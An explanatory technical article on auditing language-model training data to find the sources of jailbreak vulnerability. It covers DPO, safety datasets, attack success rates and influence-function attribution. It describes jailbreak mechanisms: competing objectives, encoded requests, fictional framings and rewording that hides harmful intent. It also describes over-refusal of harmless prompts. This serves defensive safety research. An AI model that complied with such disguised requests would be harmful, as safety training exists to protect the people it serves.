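# Auditing training data to trace the sources of jailbreak vulnerability in language models

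## How refusal is trained, how it fails, and what counts as a cause in the data

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or fragment of a word. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People have found and shared jailbreaks since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

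Most work on jailbreaks starts with the finished model. Researchers attack it, count how often the attacks succeed, and patch the weaknesses they find. An auditor of training data instead looks for the examples, or the missing examples, that left the model open to attack, then tests whether changing them would have made a difference. This requires access to the data, which the makers of the best-known models do not publish. Much of the auditing research therefore uses Olmo and Tülu, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 releases even the individual responses it trained on, so outsiders have been able to trace a rise in harmful compliance to particular training examples.

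### Where a model learns to refuse

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says the main pretraining phase of its 7-billion-parameter model used 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text, but has not yet been trained to answer questions or to decline them.

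The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers train the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Most of these examples concern mathematics, code and general chat. A small part is *safety data*, meant to teach the model when to refuse. In the SFT mix for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, safety data makes up roughly 90,000 of 2.27 million examples, or 4%. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an earlier recipe with a larger share, about 111,000 of 939,000 prompts, or 12%. For safety data, both recipes draw on the same three public collections, which mix direct harmful requests, harmful requests in adversarial wording, and harmless requests that a model should answer.

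After SFT, many developers use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 uses about 12,000 safety prompts at this stage. A final stage of reinforcement learning (RL) mostly rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

Open checkpoints (copies of the model saved at each training stage) let researchers see where refusal appears. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints. Another model judged whether each answer gave substantive help. The table shows their results for the non-reasoning branch alongside the safety score Ai2 reported, where higher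 is better.

| Checkpoint | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | Harmful answers, AILuminate | Ai2's safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | – |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 89.5 |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 89.9 |
| After RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 87.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement arrives by the end of SFT. (A rambling continuation with nothing useful in it also counts as safe, so the base model's 39% does not mean that it refused the other 61%.) SFT changes a great deal else, so the timing alone does not show that the safety data caused the improvement. *Tulu 3* provides more direct evidence. Its developers trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the full SFT mix and another on the mix without the safety data. Without that data, the average safety score over six tasks fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. The safety data therefore matters a lot,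 though the remaining score of 74.7 suggests that something else also contributes.

The effect of training after SFT is less clear. The rise in harmful answers after DPO is only about ten prompts on SORRY-Bench, which could be noise, since Latif and colleagues got 3.9% instead of 3.0% when they evaluated the same SFT checkpoint a second time. The rise on AILuminate is larger than that difference. Ai2's own score does not decline after DPO at this size, but it drops from 92.1 to 88.9 in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 went from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end. Sun, Conmy and Engels likewise found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in an Olmo 3 model strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO. The direction of the change is fairly consistent across these measurements, though its size varies, which raises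 the question of how preference training could undo refusals.

### What DPO does with a single pair

The answer lies in the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined it for a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>* as

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

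averaged over all pairs. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how strongly training ties the model to the reference. Inside the brackets, then, is a margin: how much the model has moved towards the preferred response since SFT, minus how much it has moved towards the rejected one. A larger margin gives a smaller loss.

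Suppose the dataset reverses the labels on a pair of responses to a harmful request, marking a compliant answer as preferred and a refusal as rejected. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the model can give only these two responses, that the SFT checkpoint complies 5% of the time and refuses 95%, and that β is 0.1.

At the start of DPO, the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. If training then raises the probability of compliance from 5% to 20%, the first logarithm becomes log(0.20/0.05) = 1.386 and the second becomes log(0.80/0.95) = −0.172. Their difference is 1.558, which multiplied by β gives a margin of 0.156, and the loss drops to 0.618. The table continues the calculation and adds the loss for the same pair with the correct labels.

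| Probability of complying | Probability of refusing | Loss if compliance is preferred | Loss if refusal is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.618 | 0.774 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.557 | 0.851 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.441 | 1.030 |

When compliance is preferred, the loss falls with every step towards compliance. It is still falling at 95%, by which point the model has reversed what it learned in SFT. Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model. It raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is largest where the model ranks the two wrongly. In this example, the weight starts at 0.5 and has fallen only to 0.36 by the last row. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the request is harmful, so which response becomes more likely depends only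 on the preference label.

One such pair among a few hundred thousand would have little effect, and pairs with the opposite labels counteract it. However, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri for the interpretability company Goodfire, found many pairs of this kind in the published preference data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

### How refusal fails

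A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. Latif and colleagues also reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in twenty styles, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, complied with 13% of the original requests but 92% of those in the most effective style.

The usual summary of such results is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test prompts, or of sampled responses to them, on which the model complies. This rate depends on what counts as complying. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sorted responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and for some attacks most responses were unclear. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, drew twenty responses per prompt and counted every coherent one that was not a refusal. Latif and colleagues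 required substantive help. The definition can affect the rate more than the training under study does. The SFT checkpoint that gave harmful answers to 3.0% of SORRY-Bench requests under their main judge scored 14.2% under the benchmark's own judge. Comparing rates from different papers is therefore unreliable, and an auditor has to hold the prompts and the judge fixed.

A model can also fail through *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, apparently because its developer had trained it against harmful role play. It also refused a harmless control request written in the same role-play wording. Any change to the data that lowers the attack success rate must also be tested for over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything would have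 an attack success rate of zero.

The search for the origin of jailbreaks in training goes back largely to the same 2023 paper, in which Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that they said "can be traced down to the level of data and training".

The first way refusal fails is through *competing objectives*. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, the researchers attached formatting rules to harmful requests that made an ordinary refusal hard to write. GPT-4 complied with 25% of 32 requests. When the researchers inverted the rules, it complied with none. The attack works by making the model choose between following formatting rules and refusing harmful requests, both of which a good assistant should do.

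If this is the main explanation, an auditor would find no small subset of the data responsible. The examples that push towards compliance would be ordinary, correct instances of following instructions, spread thinly over the whole dataset, and removing enough of them to matter would make the model less useful. Wei and colleagues similarly argued that the root cause is probably the optimization objective, not the dataset or the size of the model. Their example was an earlier preference-training method that penalises the model for drifting away from its base model. DPO constrains the model in a similar way, through β and the reference model. In *Tulu 3*, the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2 when a large set of everyday chats unrelated to safety was removed. This weakly fits the predicted pattern, but a difference of two points between single training runs could easily be chance.

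The other explanation is *mismatched generalization*, which occurs when safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining. A model learns many languages, formats and text encodings from its pretraining corpus, while the safety data consists mostly of plainly worded requests. If the model can understand a harmful request in another form but has not learned to refuse it in that form, it answers. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with harmful requests in a standard text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its responses were unclear. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%.

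Here the evidence would be a type of input that is common enough in pretraining for the model to master it but absent from the safety data. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the existing safety examples, and removing any of them would achieve nothing. The remedy would be to add examples of the missing type.

Wei and colleagues could not check either prediction because the models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic and the training data was secret. They wrote only that safety training was "likely" to lack such inputs, and they called for open replications of safety-trained models so that others could check.

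### Five places a weakness could come from

The two explanations are about how training works in general. An auditor examining a particular dataset needs a more concrete list of possible causes, and five appear in the research.

The plainest cause is *harmful examples*, in which the training response does what a safe model should refuse to do. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes preference pairs in the public Olmo and Tülu data in which the prompt uses a fictional setting to justify a harmful request and the preferred response complies. Such examples can enter the data without anyone planting them, when a human or model annotator rates vivid and obliging answers highly.

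*Mislabelled examples* contain the right material with the wrong label, like the pair in the calculation above. In preference data, a pair that prefers compliance is arguably both harmful and mislabelled. The practical difference is in the repair, since deleting a harmful example only stops the model from learning from it, while correcting a mislabelled one also teaches the model the right behaviour. When Xiao and Aranguri retrained OLMo 2, swapping the labels on suspect pairs reduced harmful responses more than deleting those pairs did.

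A *coverage gap* is a kind of harmful request, or a way of phrasing one, that the safety data does not contain. The term describes mismatched generalization in terms of what the dataset lacks.

Another cause is *later training that erodes refusal*. A model may learn to refuse from good safety data, and a later stage may then weaken what it learned. The drop in safety scores between SFT and DPO may be an example. Customers can also weaken refusal by fine-tuning a finished model on their own data, even if each example is harmless when read alone. An auditor who inspects only the safety data will miss this cause.

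Finally, a vulnerability may come from random choices in training, such as the initial values of the model's parameters and the order of the examples, rather than from the data. Chang and colleagues found that two pretraining runs on the same data can produce models that are vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks.

These sources can occur together. A coverage gap might go unnoticed until a later round of DPO weakens whatever refusal had carried over to the uncovered requests, and it would then be hard to tell which of the two caused the vulnerability.

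### What it means for data to be a cause

Finding a suspicious example is not the same as showing that it did anything. A dataset can contain a compliant answer to a harmful request that had no effect on the model, because thousands of refusals outweighed it. The useful notion of cause is counterfactual: what would the model have done if the example had not been there? For a training set *D*, a subset *S* of it, and the attack success rate ASR, the effect of the subset is

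$$\Delta(S) = \mathrm{ASR}(D) - \mathrm{ASR}(D \text{ without } S)$$

with everything else the same: the starting checkpoint, the training settings, the test prompts and the judge. A positive value means that the subset made the model easier to jailbreak. A negative value means that it offered protection, which is what one would expect for safety data.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports attack success rates for a small Qwen 3 model under an automated attack called GCG. The rate was 47.7% after training on the full dataset and 37.0% after training without the examples that the paper's method had flagged, so Δ in the formula is 10.7 percentage points. When the researchers instead removed examples at random, the rate rose to 52.0%, which is 15 points higher than after removing the flagged examples. This control is essential because training on less data changes a model whichever examples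 are removed. An effect of this kind is always specific to the test used to measure it. Under a different attack, removing the flagged examples produced a smaller drop, from 43.0% to 36.3%, and the first of those figures had an uncertainty of 4.4 points.

An example's effect also depends on the rest of the dataset. Suppose two near-identical examples are each enough to teach a model a bad habit. Removing only one changes nothing because the other remains, so each has an effect of zero, but removing both eliminates the habit. The effects of single examples therefore do not add up to the effect of a group, and an auditor who tests examples one by one can miss every example responsible for the habit.

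Testing them one by one is impractical. A preference dataset like Olmo 3's has about 260,000 pairs, and each Δ would require at least one new training run, in practice several, to average out chance. Researchers therefore use *data attribution* to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. Influence functions, for instance, approximate the effect of an example without retraining. *Where do LLM values come from* describes the purpose of these methods as debugging behaviours one already knows about. The methods only predict Δ, and their predictions can be wrong. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the top-scoring examples often changed a behaviour less than removing examples at random. A high score is therefore only grounds for suspecting an example, and confirming its effect requires retraining.

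### Why a missing example gets no score

Neither Δ nor the scores that approximate it can identify coverage gaps. Both apply only to examples in *D*, and an example missing from *D* cannot be removed or scored.

The scores can also mislead. Suppose the safety data has ten thousand refusals in English and none in Swahili, while the rest of the SFT mix includes a few hundred ordinary Swahili conversations. The model refuses harmful requests in English and answers them in Swahili. If an auditor ranks all the training examples by their contribution to the Swahili failures, some examples will always come out on top, and here they may well be the ordinary Swahili conversations, since those taught the model to answer in that language. Removing them and retraining might lower the attack success rate, giving a positive Δ. But the model would be safer only because it didn't understand the Swahili requests,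 just as GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from encoded requests because it didn't understand them. To catch this mistake, the auditor would need to test the model's ordinary ability in Swahili as well as measure the attack success rate.

For a gap in the data, the counterfactual adds examples. The effect is the attack success rate after training on *D* minus the rate after training on *D* plus a set of new examples. This is easy enough to run for a given set, but choosing the set is hard because the possible additions are unlimited and the dataset doesn't show which ones matter. Candidates have to come from outside the dataset, either from a list of harms, languages and formats to check the safety data against, or from the model's own failures. Over-refusal can also result from missing data. The Tülu 3 developers found that their models refused fewer safe requests once the SFT mix included contrastive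 prompts, which are harmless requests that look like ones to refuse. Ranking the existing examples would not have surfaced those prompts, because they were not yet in the data.

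## Reading safety datasets and pretraining corpora directly

Reading the data directly takes fewer resources than any other audit because it involves no training. An auditor reads a random sample, searches for particular words, runs a classifier over the rest and counts the results. Anyone who can download the data can do this, and it can reveal harmful examples, wrong labels and missing topics.

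A random sample measures common defects well and rare ones badly. If 40% of a dataset has some defect, a sample of 500 will usually estimate that share to within about four percentage points. If only one example in a thousand has it, the sample has a 61% chance of containing none. Searches and classifiers can cover the whole dataset, but a search finds only the wording an auditor thought to look for, and a classifier mislabels some examples.

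### Who wrote and labelled the data

Anthropic released the HH-RLHF dataset in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) counted more than 200 models trained on it. To create the data, crowdworkers talked to a language model and compared pairs of responses. For the helpful portion, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful response. For the harmless portion, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm, hoping for more varied conversations.

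For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) reused opening questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations and had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, answer each one several times. More than 70 crowdworkers judged the answers against 14 categories of harm, then ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) automated more of the process for *PKU-SafeRLHF*, using language models to write over three quarters of the 44,600 prompts and having people and an AI system label the answers together.

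The safety data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 comes from three newer collections: WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot. To make WildJailbreak, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests and as many harmless ones that resemble them (*WildTeaming at Scale*, 2024). Language models then reworded these in the style of jailbreaks from real chat logs, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. The full set has 262,000 examples. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) built WildGuardMix, a set of 92,000 examples, to train a classifier that detects harm and refusals. GPT-4 labelled the synthetic responses, and three people labelled each item in the test portion. CoCoNot is a synthetic set that covers harmful requests as well as questions that a model should not simply answer for other reasons, for example because they are incomplete.

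BeaverTails and WildGuardMix are not fully independent, because both contain prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote. Questions those workers didn't think to ask can therefore be missing from both datasets.

### What the labels mean

The most thorough published reading of HH-RLHF is the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues. They sampled 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless portion and labelled them by hand. The model refused or explained why the subject was harmful in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to give a usable answer, for instance by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

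The crowdworkers had not necessarily made mistakes, since they were choosing the less harmful of two responses and often both were harmful. Sampling error on these figures is under two points, but the categories are a matter of judgement. When the auditors labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the overall shares hardly changed.

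Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, encountered the same property of the data using an automatic method. Their algorithm converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the texts closest to it, and flags its label if it differs from theirs. For HH-RLHF, they split each pair and labelled the preferred conversation harmless and the other harmful. The algorithm flagged 15.1% of these labels. A classifier trained on the uncorrected labels scored 49.7% on held-out examples, no better than chance. Labels that rank two responses apparently provide very little information about whether either one is safe.

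The algorithm flagged 7.0% of labels in BeaverTails, 4.5% in an early version of SafeRLHF and 12.4% in Anthropic's red-team data. For comparison, *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average error rate of 3.4% in the test sets of ten popular machine-learning datasets. But Zhu and colleagues checked flags by hand only on a dataset of web comments, where annotators confirmed 415 of 1,000 flagged errors. The annotators also rejected 189 of 1,000 labels that the algorithm had not flagged. Since the algorithm flagged under 5% of the comments, these results imply that the annotators would have rejected about a fifth of all the labels. The flagged share is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate, because the algorithm both flags correct labels and misses wrong ones.

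Human disagreement limits what we can conclude from any such rate. BeaverTails annotators agreed on 82% of safe-or-unsafe labels but only 61% of harmlessness rankings, where choosing randomly between two responses would produce 50% agreement. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that three people unanimously overturned BeaverTails labels at a rate of 14.7%. However, that audit concentrated on cases originally labeled safe that an automatic system flagged as violations, so the rate may not hold for the whole dataset.

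*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) tried to make relabelling less subjective by deriving each preference from written rules and recorded judgements about the prompt and responses. Of 481 safety pairs, 465 received a usable label, and 65 of those (14%) reversed the original. Substituting another language model's judgements about the prompts reversed 46 of the 465 new labels and removed 10, so even a rule-based audit depends noticeably on who or what applies the rules.

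The accuracy of automatic counts depends on the labelling method and on what is being labelled. Rao and colleagues had people relabel 500 items from WildGuardMix, and the majority vote matched GPT-4 on 92% of labels for prompt harm and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for response harm. On a separate set of responses, GPT-4 detected refusals with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 98, against 71 for a simpler method that used a list of refusal phrases. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), an automatic judge had labelled 218,901 responses as refusals, and a further check flagged 36.5% of them as probably not refusals. People reviewed 138 of these flags and confirmed 123.

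### Missing phrasings and obvious wording

With a list of harms, it is fairly easy to count which topics a dataset covers, but the ways people phrase requests are harder to enumerate. *WildTeaming at Scale* used GPT-4 to identify tactics, meaning the ways a prompt disguises or reframes a harmful request, and then grouped similar ones. A sample of 500 HH-RLHF prompts contained 66 distinct tactics, and 500 from Safe-RLHF contained 84, while 666 prompts from DAN, a public collection of jailbreaks, contained 510. DAN prompts also combined more tactics, averaging 6.6 each compared with about 2 in the safety datasets. The exact counts depend on GPT-4 and on how finely the tactics are grouped, but the large difference between DAN and the safety datasets probably doesn't.

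A pipeline can also create gaps unintentionally. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model generates refusals and a check accepts or rejects each one. If a harmful prompt never gets an accepted refusal, it drops out of the training set. The lost prompts are likely to be the ones the generating model found hardest to refuse, where examples would help most. The proposed fixes are to retry those prompts or to pair them with a general refusal that doesn't mention the topic.

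Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, studied AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models. They examined another kind of narrowness, the dependence on words that make the harmful purpose obvious. The most frequent words and phrases in both collections were overtly criminal or sensitive, or expressed an intention to avoid detection. People trying to get past a safety filter seldom write this way.

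AdvBench's 520 requests were also repetitive. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% had a near-identical counterpart in the set. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equal-sized sample of school mathematics problems.

Golchin and Wetter then rewrote the requests to remove the obviously alarming wording while keeping the harmful intent. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. The rewriting changed more than vocabulary, so the full increase can't be attributed to trigger words alone. The increase does suggest that low attack success rates on these tests partly reflect how well models recognise alarming language. Golchin and Wetter argue that similar wording affects safety training too. That is plausible, but AdvBench and HarmBench are test sets,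 and their flaws don't prove that the models' training data has the same flaws.

### Searching a pretraining corpus

Reading samples is unlikely to turn up rare text in a corpus of trillions of tokens. One alternative is to run a classifier over every document and count those it marks as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues cite several earlier scans of web text that found hate speech, sexually explicit material and other toxic content.

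Such counts need care because harmful documents are rare. Suppose that one document in a thousand is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million documents, it will flag 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged documents are harmful. An auditor has to check a sample of the flagged documents by hand before reporting a total. A filter built on the same classifier would remove about eleven harmless documents for each harmful one.

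The other approach is exact-match search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's response with everything the model trained on, which for one OLMo 2 model is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each one. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other and lets a search discard half the remaining list at each step, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

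For each position in the response, the tool finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps only the most distinctive runs, about 23 for a typical response of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the prompt and response. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. The index includes the SFT and preference data, so an auditor could check whether a harmful answer repeats the wording of a compliant training response.

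Liu and colleagues present case studies of factual claims, story phrases and arithmetic, but none involving harmful text or a jailbreak. They also warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the output. For jailbreaks, a match may show where the model learned dangerous information, but it doesn't explain why the model failed to refuse, which is what an auditor needs to know.

If the pretraining corpus is open, an auditor could also search it for jailbreak prompts that circulate online. *Gate AI* (2026) states that public collections of prompt injections, a related type of attack that hides instructions in text a model processes, "almost certainly" appear in pretraining data, but it offers no measurement.

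A search that finds no jailbreaks would be weak evidence that the data contains none, because people constantly reword jailbreaks and exact matching fails on altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this failure on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a ranking metric. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that also appeared in many unrelated documents.

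### Test prompts in the training data

Exact matching can also be used to keep test prompts out of the training data. If a model has trained on a refusal of a particular test prompt, its attack success rate on that test will be lower than on new prompts of equal difficulty.

The standard remedy compares *n-grams*, or runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. For example, the test prompt "How do I kill a Python process", a harmless question that a model might wrongly refuse, contains three runs of five words. The training prompt "How do I kill a frozen process" shares one of them. A rule that deletes training prompts sharing at least half of the runs would remove an exact copy but keep this prompt. "What command stops a running Python script" shares none, although it means nearly the same thing as the test prompt. Shorter runs or a lower threshold would catch more rewordings but delete more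 unrelated prompts.

Overlap between training and test data is a particular risk in safety research because many datasets descend from the same sources. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the harmlessness examples in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, come from Anthropic's data, so a model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset would have an advantage on them. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) took the attack prompts for training a jailbreak detector from the same public collection as the 100 jailbreaks in its test set. The researchers describe the two sets as distinct, but prompts from one collection can be close variants of each other, and word matching would miss many of these. AdvBench is repetitive, so splitting it at random into training and test halves creates the same problem.

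### Testing whether a defect matters

A defect found by reading the data is only a hypothesis about the model until retraining shows an effect. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports some of the experiments needed, which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on versions of the general dataset behind Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. The table shows attack success rates on direct requests from HarmBench and on two sets of jailbreaks.

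| Fine-tuning data | HarmBench | DAN | WildJailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 mix | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% |
| Mix without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| No refusals, plus older public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% |
| No refusals, plus WildJailbreak direct requests | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% |
| No refusals, plus WildJailbreak adversarial requests | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% |
| No refusals, plus both kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |

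The researchers noticed that some responses in the Tülu 2 mix begin with a refusal and then comply. They considered these too contradictory to learn from, and used refusal keywords to remove every response that contained a refusal. The attack success rate on HarmBench nearly tripled. Because the filter also removed valid refusals, the experiment does not show the effect of removing only the contradictory ones, but it does show that a group of examples can protect the model on balance even when some are visibly flawed.

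Adding the older public safety data in the third row, which included HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, made the model slightly worse on direct requests, and its refusals of harmful prompts on XSTest fell from 79.5% to 72.0%. The researchers suggest that the preferred responses in such datasets are only better than the alternative, and so make poor examples to imitate. This fits the finding that 43.7% of the preferred HH-RLHF conversations were harmful, though the increase on HarmBench is only about eleven prompts. The same row shows a large improvement on DAN and very little on WildJailbreak. The added data also included DAN, so overlap with the test may explain some of the improvement.

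HH-RLHF had a different effect when Chehbouni and colleagues used it for preference training. They fine-tuned three small models on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. The resulting models refused between 44% and 63% of harmful XSTest prompts, compared with about 1% or less for models trained only on the helpful portion of the dataset. Under DPO, a model can still learn something useful from a harmful preferred response if the rejected one is worse. The comparison with Llama 2 is loose because the models and tests differ. Some of the refusals may be spurious, because the researchers counted them by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models had learned to apologise for not understanding. One might expect this, since 44.5% of the preferred conversations in the dataset contained no usable answer.

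They also tested a suspected cause of over-refusal. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless portion of HH-RLHF than in the helpful one, which might teach a model to treat them as signs of danger. Removing the roughly 4% of training pairs whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms lowered GPT-2's refusals of harmless prompts from 33.7% to 23.2%, but also lowered its refusals of harmful prompts from 61.2% to 49.2%. OPT improved less than GPT-2, and Pythia did not improve. There was no control that removed as many pairs at random, so the results only partly support the explanation.

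The evidence for the gap in phrasing is much stronger. Training on WildJailbreak's direct requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to HarmBench, yet the model still complied with 57.5% of the WildJailbreak test prompts. Training on adversarial requests reduced that to 2.5%. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, which inflates the result, but attack success on DAN also fell from 66.0% to 16.0%. The harmless examples were just as necessary. When the researchers added only the harmful half of WildJailbreak, the model refused 54.4% of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% when they added both halves.

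## Scoring training examples by their effect on the model

Data attribution tries to measure how much each training example changed the model, which an auditor cannot learn by reading the dataset. The auditor first chooses a *target*, a sample of the behaviour to explain, such as harmful answers the model gave when jailbroken. The method then scores every training example by its estimated contribution to the target, and the auditor examines, removes or corrects those with the highest scores.

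The methods fall into four families. Gradient methods estimate how training on an example shifts the model's parameters. Activation and probe methods compare the numbers the model computes internally for the example and for the target. Judging methods give a language model the text of each example and a description of the behaviour. Retraining methods train the model repeatedly on different subsets of the data and compare the results.

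### Gradients and the inverse Hessian

A model's loss on an example is low when the model gives the example's text a high probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If a training example and a harmful response have similar gradients, a step that makes the example more likely also makes the harmful response more likely.

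Influence functions, which originated in statistics in the 1970s, turn this idea into an estimate of what would happen without the example. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the derivation. Suppose that the parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss *L* over *n* training examples. If one example *z* gets a small extra weight ε, the best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$$

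The gradient is zero at a minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, and setting ε to zero, shows how the parameters start to move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here *H* is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Now let *f* measure the target behaviour, for example as the log-probability of a harmful response. By the chain rule, the influence of *z* on *f* is

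$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive score predicts that more weight on *z* would make the harmful response more likely. Removing *z* amounts to setting ε to −1/*n*, so the predicted effect of removal is −*I*(*z*)/*n*.

The inverse Hessian, *H*<sup>−1</sup>, accounts for the rest of the training data. In directions where the loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would raise the loss on many other examples, so extra weight on one example hardly moves the parameters. *H*<sup>−1</sup> shrinks the gradient in those directions and enlarges it in flat ones.

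It is also the expensive part of the formula. The Hessian of a model with *p* parameters has *p*² entries, which for 7 billion parameters is about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and the cost of inverting it grows with *p*³. Most studies of language models therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately, and within a layer it assumes that the inputs *a* are independent of the gradients *g* at the output. The layer's block of the Hessian then splits into two small matrices:

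$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full block would have 281 trillion entries. The two factors have 34 million entries in total, and inverting each separately gives the inverse of their product. A second pass over the data corrects the estimated curvature along each of the main directions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from this correction and used the simpler K-FAC, which omits it.

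LESS, a 2024 method for choosing useful fine-tuning data, does without the Hessian. It trains the model with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original parameters and adds a small set of new ones, and computes gradients only for the new set. Random projection then compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers. LESS also allows for the optimiser Adam, which rescales every coordinate of a gradient before taking a step, so that the raw gradient doesn't point where training would actually go. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a paper on a software library for attribution, give the adjusted direction as

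$$\Gamma(z) = \frac{\hat m(z)}{\sqrt{\hat v(z)} + \epsilon}$$

where *m̂* is a running average of gradients that includes the one for *z*, *v̂* is the same average for squared gradients, and ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LESS scores an example by the angle between this direction and the gradient of the target.

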